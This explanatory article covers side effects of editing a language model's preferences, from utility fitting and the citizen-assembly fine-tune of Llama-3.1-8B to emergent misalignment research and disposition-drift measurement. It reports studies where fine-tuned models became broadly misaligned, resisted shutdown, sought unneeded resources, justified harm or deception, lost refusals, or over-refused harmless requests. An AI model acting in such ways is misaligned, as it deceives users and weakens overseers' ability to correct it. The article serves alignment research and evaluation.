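# Side effects of editing a language model's preferences: capabilities, honesty and values that were not targeted

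## What a preference edit is and what counts as a side effect

A large language model is a neural network trained first to continue text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. When a capable model is asked repeatedly to choose between two outcomes, such as a national carbon tax and a federal government shutdown, it usually picks the same one. Researchers call these regularities the model's preferences. Here, a model prefers x to y if it picks x more often than y, whether or not it has feelings.

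A preference edit is training, or any other intervention, meant to change which outcomes a model prefers. A government department might want a model whose views on public spending match those of a representative group of citizens, and a company might want one that stops favouring a single party's policies. The preferences the developer sets out to change are targeted, and all others are untargeted. Because one set of weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) produces every answer the model gives, training that changes its views on taxes can also change its views on immigration, its readiness to refuse a dangerous request, or its skill at arithmetic.

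### How researchers measure preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure that several later studies borrow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and presented them to 23 models two at a time, as options A and B. They asked each model which implied state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. This is a forced choice, so the model can't reply that it has no preference.

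The order of the options can affect a model's answer. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. They interpret the constant "A" as indifference. Their data support this, because preferences became much easier to predict across a wide range of models once they averaged over the two orders, which counts a constant "A" as an even split. Their standard procedure therefore asks each question 20 times, ten in each order, and records the share of answers that favour x.

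Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. The procedure starts with random pairs, fits a provisional ranking, and uses the remaining questions for pairs whose order is still unclear and outcomes that have had few comparisons. Asking about 8,965 pairs was enough to rank the whole set.

To turn the shares into a ranking they fit a utility model, a set of numbers chosen so that preferred outcomes score higher. The type they use is Thurstonian. Its foundation, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) notes, is the law of comparative judgment that Thurstone published in 1927. Each outcome gets a bell curve in place of a single fixed value, with a mean μ and a spread σ. In every comparison the model in effect draws one value from each curve, and the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, the probability of preferring x to y depends on a single number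 z, the gap between the two means measured against their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability is then Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

In an invented example, a carbon tax has a mean of 1.2 and a new highway a mean of 0.2, and both have a spread of 1. The difference is 1.0, the denominator is √2 or about 1.41, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should choose the tax in roughly 15 answers out of 20. An edit that lowers the tax's mean to 0.2 reduces that probability to 50%. An edit that halves both spreads but leaves the means alone raises it to 92%, so a model's choices can become more consistent without any change in the means. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a recent study that uses the same method, fixes every spread at 1 and fits only the means, which makes results easier to compare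 but cannot measure changes in spread.

The formula uses only differences between mean utilities, so adding 5 to every mean changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and researchers commonly set it by centring the utilities on an average of zero. Suppose an edit lowers the utilities of 10 outcomes out of 100 by 1.0 each and changes nothing else. Centring then raises the other 90 by 0.1, although the model's choices among those 90 are unchanged. Someone who compares the centred utilities before and after the edit could mistake these 90 small increases for side effects of the edit.

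Fitting produces utilities for any data, including noise, so a utility model should be tested on how well it predicts pairs left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues got 50.3% accuracy for a hypothetical model that answers "A" or "B" at random, and 92.0% for GPT-4o.

These numbers are a weaker guide to a model in use than the 92% suggests. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of choices in five models through ordinary writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script). Across 50 outcomes, the broad order between categories held, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the running example below, was the steadiest of the five when ranking countries. Its answers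 differed significantly in 15 of 60 comparisons between contexts, against 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even so, a before-and-after comparison strictly holds only for the context in which the questions were asked.

A model's choices can also differ from how it acts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that coherent rankings of this kind did not act as incentives that improved the quality of a model's output. An edit can therefore produce the intended forced choices with little change in the model's behavior, or change its behavior with little effect on those choices.

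### Ways to edit a preference

Developers can edit a model's preferences in several ways. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset, can push the model's probabilities of answering "A" or "B" toward a target distribution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is fine-tuning on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and it doesn't change the model's weights. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found that even a line such as "you adore cheese" in the prompt shifts which tasks a model picks. Steering adds a direction to the model's internal activations while it runs. Gilg and colleagues used it to raise the chance that Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, would pick a given task from about 1% to about 99%. Direct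 weight editing changes a few weights without a full training run, usually to replace one fact or one response.

These methods disturb the rest of the model to different degrees, and the checks have to come before any fair comparison. The best-documented edit of a whole set of preferences used fine-tuning.

### The citizen assembly edit

A citizen assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who work toward agreement on a contested question. Mazeika and colleagues chose one as their target because they had found that current models cluster tightly and lean left when compared on 150 US policy proposals. They simulated the assembly, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger Meta model, playing every member.

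Mazeika and colleagues drew profiles of simulated citizens from the US Census Bureau's 2023 survey data, covering age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They then assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans with equal probability, so the assembly had no independents. For every question, six citizens voted separately, without discussion, and the share of votes for an outcome became its target probability. The instructions were also lopsided, since Democrats were told not to assume far-left ideologies and Republicans were told not to assume moderate ones. This presumably moves the target somewhat to the right of where a plain simulation would put it. They call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right for both the target and the method.

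From 373 outcomes they built 12,746 questions and used 10,196 of them to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The training minimised a sum of two terms, here for one question and one ordinary text t:

$$-p\log P(\text{A}) - (1-p)\log P(\text{B}) \;+\; \sum_{l}\lVert h^{l}(t)-h_0^{l}(t)\rVert^2$$

In the first part, p is the assembly's share of votes for option A. If four citizens out of six choose A, the loss is lowest when the model answers "A" two times in three, so the model learns how divided the assembly was as well as which side won. The second part guards against side effects by penalising any difference, layer by layer, between the internal activations h of the edited and original models on a general set of instructions. The team also froze the final layer, which turns activations into words.

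On the 2,550 held-out test questions, the original model agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time and the edited model 90.6%, a net gain of about 440 questions. The data was split by question, and each of the 373 outcomes appears in nearly 70 questions on average, so most test questions are new pairings of outcomes the model saw in training. The result therefore gives little evidence about outcomes the model had not seen.

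The second result is for what the team call utility maximisation, which is how often the model's answer to an open question is the option with the highest fitted utility. One such question asks which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The share fell from 36.6% before the edit to 30.0% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as mostly preserved, though it is also a loss of 18% of the original score. They give neither the number of questions nor a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether the drop is real. If it is, the edit may have moved the forced choices to the assembly's views while some open answers still followed the old ones.

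Their third result is a plot that maps models and simulated politicians by the similarity of their policy preferences. The edited Llama moves away from the cluster of other models, which the team took as evidence that political bias had fallen and that the edit had generalised. It is unclear from the description of the training data whether the policies behind the plot were among the 373 outcomes. If they were, the plot is weaker evidence of generalisation.

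The paper reports only those three results about the edited model, and only the second bears on side effects. On general ability, the appendix says that the second loss term "preserves performance" but gives no benchmark scores. The paper reports no tests of the edited model's refusals, harmful conduct, honesty, calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right), or preferences outside politics. This is a little surprising, because the paper measures many such things in unedited models, including preference cycles, how models trade lives in one country against lives in another, attitudes to power, and willingness to have their values changed. A diagram of the method shows unequal trade-offs between American and Norwegian lives becoming equal after the edit, but the paper does not report running that test on the edited Llama. The missing tests are not evidence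 that the edit did damage, but they mean that the best-known example of a preference edit leaves the question of side effects almost entirely open.

### Intended, entailed and collateral changes

Not every change outside the training questions is a fault, and counting them all as side effects would make any successful edit look bad. Sorting the changes by cause helps identify the side effects.

An intended change is one the developer set out to make. In the assembly edit, the intended changes are the rise from 73.2% to 90.6% and the shift on the political plot.

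An entailed change is a change in an untargeted preference that the model needs in order to stay consistent with the edit. The paper isolates none, so the example here is invented, using the paper's setting. Suppose the original model preferred a carbon tax to a new rail line, and the rail line to a cut in petrol duty. The assembly favours the duty cut over the tax, so training reverses the model's choice between those two. No training question mentions the rail line. If the model keeps both its old views about the rail line, it now prefers the cut to the tax, the tax to the rail line, and the rail line to the cut, a cycle that violates transitivity. To be consistent, the model must change at least one of the two untargeted preferences, but consistency alone does not determine which.

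So an edit can also go wrong by changing too little. *PersonaEdit* (2026) edits a model's weights to make it answer as particular users would. Accuracy rose by 49.6 points on the edited items but only 1.6 points on held-out items from the same topics, where four cases out of ten got worse. This is weak evidence about consistency, since items on one topic need not entail one another, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume related preferences will change too.

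A side effect, or collateral effect, is any change in the model that was neither intended nor required by the intended change. The only candidate in the published results is the fall in utility maximisation from 36.6% to 30.0%, if it is more than noise. The fall was not intended, and agreeing with the assembly does not require it.

Two kinds of case are hard to classify under this scheme. The first involves views that tend to go together in people but have no logical connection. A person who opposes a carbon tax is more likely to oppose gun control, but can hold either view without the other. If a model trained only on the tax also shifts on guns, that shift is a side effect, even if it was predictable. The second arises when the target itself includes a preference the developer doesn't want. A simulated assembly of Americans, for example, may well value American lives above others. If the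 training data include questions about this, a model that learns that preference has changed as it was trained to, so the change is not a side effect, even if it would dismay the developer. The remedy is to write down before training which preferences are targets and in which direction they should move, because almost any result can be described as intended afterwards.

Side effects are easy to miss. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) used weight edits to change the ethical behaviour of AI agents and reported minimal disruption, but it tested the edited models on general knowledge and reasoning, which would not reveal a change in conduct. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a direct weight edit that altered a few facts, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard set of yes-or-no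 questions about the model's character showed almost no change. In free text, however, the edited model digressed into Albanian and Soviet politics and was more likely than the original to justify harm or deception. A single edit cannot establish how common such effects are.

For a model like the edited Llama, then, there are five things to check:

- Other values, meaning preferences over outcomes that the edit did not target, including how the model trades one group's lives or welfare against another's.
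- Consistency. Do the new preferences fit with the old ones, or has the edit left cycles behind? Do open answers still agree with forced choices?
- Refusals and conduct: whether the model still declines dangerous requests, whether it has slipped into over-refusal (declining harmless ones), and whether it behaves badly on subjects that have nothing to do with the edit.
- Honesty, which covers ordinary truthfulness and also self-report, what the model says about its own preferences, values or training. An edited model that leans toward the assembly and denies having any leaning would fail here.
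- Capabilities and calibration. Knowledge, reasoning and coding need scores from both the edited and the original model, and so does the match between stated confidence and accuracy, which can slip while the other scores hold.

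## Why changes spread, and how well they can be predicted before the edit

Someone planning an edit like the citizen assembly one would want to know before training what else it will change. Researchers have proposed four main explanations of why narrow training has wide effects: the geometry of the weights, the character a model infers from its training data, internal features that several subjects share, and the erosion of earlier safety training. More than one may be right, but they suggest different checks.

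Most of the evidence comes from studies of broad misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. An assembly's views on taxes aren't harmful in that way, so the findings only partly apply to them.

### Geometry

The simplest explanation involves no character and no opinions, only the weights that all of a model's answers share.

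An invented model with two weights shows how correcting one answer can disturb another. Its answer about a carbon tax equals the first weight, its answer to an arithmetic problem equals the second, and its answer about gun control is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A developer wants to raise the tax answer by 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest, so it adds 1 to the first weight and leaves the second alone. This is the smallest change that raises the tax answer by 1, but it also raises the gun control answer by 0.6. The developer could prevent that by also subtracting 0.75 from the second weight, but this makes the overall change larger and lowers the arithmetic answer by 0.75.

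Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a general version of this. They fine-tune a model f from its original weights θ₀ to new weights θ̂ on a few examples, and define spillover as half the average squared change in its outputs on some other set of inputs D. Each training example has its own direction in the space of weights, the one along which the model's answer to it changes fastest. With few examples, fine-tuning moves the weights almost entirely within the space that these directions span. The theorem sets a minimum for the spillover:

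$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\lVert f_{\hat\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Here r₀ is the gap between the model's original answers and those in the training data, σ is the most that a step of length one can change the training answers, and c is a constant. The overlap γ is the smallest effect on D of any step of length one within the training directions. In the invented example, γ is 0.6 for the gun question and 0 for the arithmetic. The proof starts from the fact that the weights must move at least a distance proportional to ‖r₀‖/σ to close the gap. A move of that length along the training directions changes the answers on D by at least about γ times its length.

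The theorem implies that keeping the weights close to where they started, as developers often do to limit side effects, isn't enough, since even the smallest weight change that fits the data spills over. Awasthi and colleagues checked this on toy models, the largest of which had a single attention layer. They changed the labels on a small set of inputs from one population and measured the change on another. Spillover rose with the share of directions the two populations had in common. A penalty on weight movement reduced the movement but didn't eliminate the spillover.

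The theorem assumes squared error, a small gap to close, smooth behaviour near the starting weights and few examples. The last assumption matters most for the assembly edit. Because γ is a minimum, a single training direction that D ignores makes it zero, and such a direction becomes more likely as the dataset grows. With 10,196 questions, the theorem probably guarantees almost nothing, but that doesn't show the edit is safe. It also isn't evidence against the edit's safeguard, which penalised changes in the model's activations on general instructions. This penalty acts on the model's behaviour rather than on how far its weights move, though it protects only texts that resemble those instructions.

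### The character behind the answers

A language model first learns to continue text by every kind of author and character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. To predict what an example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expect training to make the assistant more like that character. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so a model trained to do it becomes more malicious in other situations.

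The best evidence for this is that the framing of the data changes the result. When the prompts explicitly request insecure code, training on the same code no longer produces broad misalignment, presumably because complying with a request is weak evidence of a person's motives. Marks and colleagues also cite a model trained on many statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told it was Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training contained no demonstrations of this. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

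The persona account is hard to apply to the assembly edit. The training data record how six simulated citizens divided, and a split such as two-thirds for a carbon tax doesn't describe one person's vote. The model might infer a moderate, an average American or a pollster, each with different views on religion or foreign aid. Anyone using the account to forecast side effects should write down the expected character before training, because it is easy to find one that fits the results afterwards.

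*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why training doesn't teach only the narrow behaviour. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. This is probably because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both to give bad advice and to limit it to medicine, and purely medical data doesn't teach that limit.

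Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under many learning-rate schedules, to see whether any would teach the advice equally well while doing less harm elsewhere. Some runs seemed to beat others by 16 or 17 points out of 100 when tested on 24 questions, but the largest gap was about 2 points on 320 questions. They tried only one model and one dataset here, but the result suggests that tuning the learning rate is unlikely to make an edit narrow.

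Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the character exists before the edit. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers twice, after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Since the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflects who the model was told is speaking. These differences lay in similar directions across four unrelated domains. When Nadaf removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data, the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. A serious drawback is that the removal also eliminated the behaviour the training was meant to teach. Adding the persona directions to the model without any fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up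 to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains also made the misalignment worse, as one would expect if each domain is further evidence about the same speaker.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues against the persona account on the grounds that if training swapped in an evil character, harm should show up more or less everywhere. The researchers took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and measured how far each lay from the average of the training prompts in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the nearest prompts drew the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. In a matching test, four models prompted to act evil showed no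 consistent pattern (−0.08 on average).

The result is evidence against a uniform switch of character, but a character that appears mostly in familiar settings could still produce it. Single prompts are also a little harder to predict than the correlation of −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and showed results for the best-performing layer.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart, and tests this by having models answer questionnaires as many different people. If this is right, checking an edited model only in its default voice could miss part of the damage.

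### Features that link opinions

People's opinions on different subjects tend to go together, and a model trained on their writing may store them that way. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for this link between topics in four small models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For each of six topics, including crime, immigration and the economy, they fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy and recorded which neurons differed most between the two. They used the term "general political neurons" for those that differed on all six topics, which made up about 4.35% of the total. About another 0.65% were specific to a topic.

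They then copied the general neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original while it wrote, and its answers moved right on every topic. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mainly moved its answers on that topic. So a developer who shifts a model's view on a carbon tax through the general neurons should expect its view on gun control to shift too, even though neither view logically implies the other.

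Freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the shift on other topics by an average of 20%, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues. This seems to be an absolute figure, since in their scores for Llama-3.1-8B the average shift falls from about 0.63 to 0.42, a relative drop of a third. Freezing random neurons didn't help. Either way, most of the spread remains, so these neurons are only part of the mechanism. Finding them also took a dozen trial edits per model, so the method doesn't make it easier to predict the spread before an edit.

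### Erosion of safety training

Fine-tuning can also remove safety behavior. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this even when the new data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several possible reasons from earlier research. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. Its data is also tiny next to the pretraining data, so the model may easily return to its pretrained behavior. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that routes a dangerous request to a refusal, and that this explains why safety behavior is both fragile and recoverable.

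If fine-tuning only erodes safety training, the content of the new data should matter little. The evidence on that is mixed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, as erosion would predict, but the most downvoted caused more. The researchers also compared the fine-tuned models with the original pretrained model, which had no safety training. If fine-tuning only removed the safety training, the two should do badly on the same questions, but the correlation between their results was only about 0.3.

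*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) more cleanly separates the effect of disturbing a model's representations from the effect of the training data's content. It uses reward models, which score answers for use in training other models. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful pairs raised their preference for harm from 0% to between 87.6% and 95.5%. Fine-tuning on politeness pushed their internal representations of sound and harmful answers together just as much, but did not flip their preference to harm. Language models trained on the same pairs changed much less, so the size of the effect may be specific to reward models.

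For the edited Llama the explanations lead to different expectations, none of which Mazeika and colleagues tested:

| Explanation | What should move in the edited Llama | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Any answer that depends on the same weight directions as the policy questions, whatever its subject | Large changes where measured overlap is small |
| Persona | The traits of whoever would vote this way, including tone and non-political opinions | Changes only on questions that look like the training questions |
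| Shared features | Other political topics, in the same left-right direction | Gun control stays put while non-political answers move |
| Erosion | Refusals, about as much as after harmless training of the same size | Refusals hold, or weaken only with certain political targets |

### Forecasting from the training data

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well a careful reader can foresee side effects. They did so because Anthropic had found after deployment that a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Only dozens of such cases were known, so Ye and colleagues built a search for more.

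They chose eight behaviours, including encouraging self-harm, resisting shutdown, writing as if in the nineteenth century, and a preference for academia. A dataset qualified if fine-tuning on it raised one of these behaviours above the model's starting rate. They also scored how natural each dataset looked beside real training data and how surprising its effect was. To measure surprise, they had three versions of GPT-5.6 read the dataset and pick the behaviour it would induce from a list, and the score was the share that picked wrong. In a second version of this score, a model made four guesses without a list, and the score depended on how close the best guess came.

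The search fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on sets of about 150 questions and answers. One method evolved short descriptions of datasets and kept the best. Another trained a generator to rewrite ordinary data. Two more instructed a teacher model to show the target trait, then used its answers or its likelihoods to shape ordinary-looking data. Stronger judges that the search had never used then rescored the 9,119 candidate datasets, and 6,575 passed. One of these contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The teacher methods did best when the target was a preference, so data can pass on a preference without mentioning it.

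In the human test, 25 machine learning researchers each read nine datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would induce. Ye and colleagues dropped four researchers who failed an attention check, which left 168 guesses on 64 datasets. The remaining researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and a frontier model was right 86% of the time.

Chance is as high as 50% because most of the datasets induce several behaviours, and Ye and colleagues decided after the study to count any of them as correct. When only the behaviour each dataset was built for counts, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% by chance. Much of the model's remaining success came from answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induce. Always giving that answer would have been correct about 67% of the time, more often than the researchers were.

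The 63% figure isn't a reliable estimate of a team's own odds. Ye and colleagues searched for data that hides its effects, so effects may be easier to predict from ordinary data, and the study doesn't show how often ordinary data has such effects. On the other hand, the researchers chose from a list of eight behaviours, which a team wouldn't have. The effects are often modest, and some vanished when Ye and colleagues retrained on the same data. But the effects weren't limited to one small model, as 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested. Among the most surprising datasets, the figure was 53%.

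### Forecasting from the unedited model

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the original model's activations on each test question to predict how harmless its answers would be after fine-tuning. The activations accounted for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. The typical error was about 16–21 points out of 100, compared with about 24–26 when guessing the average every time.

The predictor was fitted to scores from the fine-tuned model, so it is less of a forecast than it sounds. The result shows that a question's vulnerability is partly visible before the edit, but a team can't use the predictor to find out in advance whether harm will appear, because getting those scores requires running the edit.

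Li and colleagues' distance measure is more useful because it needs no scores from after the edit. A team could rank its test questions by closeness to the training data and examine the nearest first. The format of the data matters as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in another format, such as advice rewritten as code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. The assembly edit trained the model on forced choices between A and B, so its effects may be strongest on other forced choices and weaker in conversation. Li and colleagues also found that eight harmful examples in the prompt produced a different pattern of harm than fine-tuning did, which is a reason for caution about using few-shot prompting as a quick preview of an edit.

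Nadaf measured how far the first step of training pushed the model toward a misaligned answer on each test question. This predicted how far the model's answer to that question would shift over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. But the forecast mostly reflected how easily each answer shifts under any training. Insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material gave similar forecasts, and ordinary chat data pushed the model toward misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did.

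### What reading the data can settle

A team can learn exactly what the target is by reading the training data. From the assembly's vote shares, it can work out which other changes the target entails and spot any preference it doesn't want. It can ask what kind of person would give these answers, and whether the prompts give an innocent reason for them. It can also check whether any examples show where the new behaviour should stop.

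*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but its researchers then noticed that the good and bad answers differed in length. Once they matched the lengths, they could push the model back and forth between aligned and misaligned behavior repeatedly. A team should therefore compare its data with the model's usual answers in length and format as well as content.

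By reading the training data, a team can't tell how large an effect will be, rule out a trait that isn't mentioned in the data, or anticipate how the wording of a question will change the result. Li and colleagues found that adding a random token or two to the end of a question could swing a fine-tuned model's harm rating by 50 points or more, and distance from the training data did not predict the swings. A strong language model is worth using as a second reader, since one outperformed the researchers in Ye and colleagues' study. The team could also screen the data with persona vectors. A pilot edit on a few hundred of the 10,196 questions would add evidence that reading can't provide, but finding no side effects in the pilot wouldn't rule them out for the full dataset, because a small run may miss an effect that appears in a longer one.

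## Measuring the unedited model and deciding how small a change must be caught

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so its answers before and after an edit may differ even if the edit had no effect. To attribute a difference to the edit, a team has to know how much the original model's answers vary and how small a change its tests can detect.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) works through the whole procedure on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is the model in the assembly edit, and Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned both on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The tests covered self-interest (whether a model takes resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need), acceptance of being stopped or corrected, and refusal of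 harmful requests. The effect sizes may not carry over to an assembly's votes, but the method should work for any edit, since it only compares answers to a fixed set of questions.

### Fixing the questions before training

Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest and 30 on oversight, each in six wordings, and added 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sorted every reply into a few categories, only one of which counted as aligned. For the self-interest questions, a reply had to decline the extra resource to count as aligned, so hedging didn't qualify. The score is the share of aligned replies, and the drift is the change in that share in percentage points.

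In a trial run on seven dispositions, self-interest scores fell by about 18 points after harmful training, and Kaplan chose self-interest for the main study partly for that reason. The largest of several noisy results tends to be inflated by luck, so Kaplan replaced the trial questions with these, and the drop came out at 12.1 points. A single overall score would have hidden the drop in the trial run, because the average across all seven dispositions fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise.

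For the assembly edit, the team would write down the outcomes it will compare, the wording of each question, both orders of the options, the sampling settings, the judge, and the comparison that will count as the result. The unedited model should start well away from 0% and 100% on each set of questions. Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 96% of the self-interest questions with reasoning on, which left almost no room to detect an improvement. It is also useful to keep every reply so that it can be rescored, as Kaplan later did with a second judge that used a seven-point scale.

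### The null test

Kaplan had every version of each model answer every question twice. Both sets of answers come from the same weights, so the true difference is zero and any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, in either direction. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as a 5% error rate predicts. If it had excluded zero in ten cases, the error bars would have been too narrow.

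The team could run a null test on preferences by asking the unedited Llama to choose between the outcomes in each pair in two separate rounds, fitting a utility model to each round, and measuring how much the two sets of utilities differ. If the utilities shift by no more than this after the edit, the shift isn't evidence of a side effect.

The null test also helps identify the sources of noise. The models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons and the judge for only 2% to 16%, so more questions would improve precision far more than a better judge. Readings of the same unmodified Qwen also differed by up to about 3 points between rented servers, which is a good reason to run the original and edited models side by side.

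When a forced-choice question has a one-word answer such as "A", the evaluator can read the model's probability for that word directly, which removes the randomness of sampling (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Open answers don't allow this, so the evaluator has to ask each question several times. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), because that changes the model's behaviour and can make the scores vary more between questions.

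### A neutral control and several doses

Each of Kaplan's training sets had 6,000 medical questions, and only the share of harmful answers varied. The control, a copy of the model trained only on correct answers, was needed because correct medical advice also changed the models. Training on it lowered the rate at which Llama refused harmful requests by 19 percentage points compared with the unmodified model, and the rate for Qwen with reasoning off by 31 points. Both figures are rough because they come from 35 requests, with which Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more. Without the control, a team would have attributed the whole drop in refusals to the harmful advice.

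A team needs to compare the edited model with both the original and the control. The comparison with the original measures the whole change users will experience, including whatever any fine-tuning would have caused. Comparing with the control isolates the part caused by the content of the data, so the team can judge whether different data would help.

A good control for the assembly edit might be to train the model, with the same training settings, on 10,196 questions in the same A-or-B format about neutral facts, such as which of two rivers is longer. Training it on its own existing answers wouldn't work, because it would have almost nothing to learn and its weights would barely move.

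The team can then mix the two sets to produce several doses, for example with assembly votes making up 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the questions. A side effect that grows steadily with the dose is hard to attribute to chance. A smaller dose may also achieve most of the intended change with less of the unwanted change. At least one dose should have a second training run with a different random seed. Kaplan's two Llama runs on fully harmful advice gave self-interest drifts of −30.6 and −25.3 points, so chance differences between runs can move the result by several points.

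### Testing with reasoning on and off

Kaplan's table of self-interest drift compares each dose with the control. A minus sign means the model gave the aligned answer less often.

| Share of harmful advice | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | no run |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | no run |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
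| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The two Qwen columns come from the same weights, tested with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Qwen seemed largely unaffected until harmful examples made up nearly all of the training data. But the version trained on 75% harmful data, which passed with reasoning on, was 30 points less aligned with reasoning off. Its internal activations were consistent with the reasoning-off result, having moved 71% as far along a direction associated with power-seeking as those of the version trained only on harmful data.

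A little reasoning hid most of the change. When Kaplan let the model reason for up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the drift at 75% harmful fell from 21 points to 5, even though the cap usually cut the model off before it finished reasoning. The model didn't seem to be concealing bad intentions, since under 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, or reasoning may bring back the effects of the developer's earlier safety training. Part of the drop also comes from the scoring scale, because reasoning pushed every version toward the top score, where differences between versions are harder to see.

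Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, so a test with reasoning on covers only that setting. A test with reasoning off shows more of what training did to the weights, but it can overstate the effects that users of the reasoning version will see. Intended changes may also depend on the setting. Data in the assembly's format contains no reasoning either, so a reasoning model trained on it might agree with the assembly when it answers at once but return to its old views after thinking. Evaluators should also report how they handle unfinished replies. Kaplan's control ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the questions, and asking again until it finished may have hidden some of the drift.

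### How many answers a test needs

How small a change must be caught depends on how much harm it would do if missed. In an invented example, the unedited model wrongly declines 3% of harmless requests, and a government department expects a million such requests a month. If the rate rose to 5%, the model would wrongly decline another 20,000 requests every month, so the department decides it must catch a rise of that size.

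If each answer is an independent sample, the number of answers needed from each model is:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

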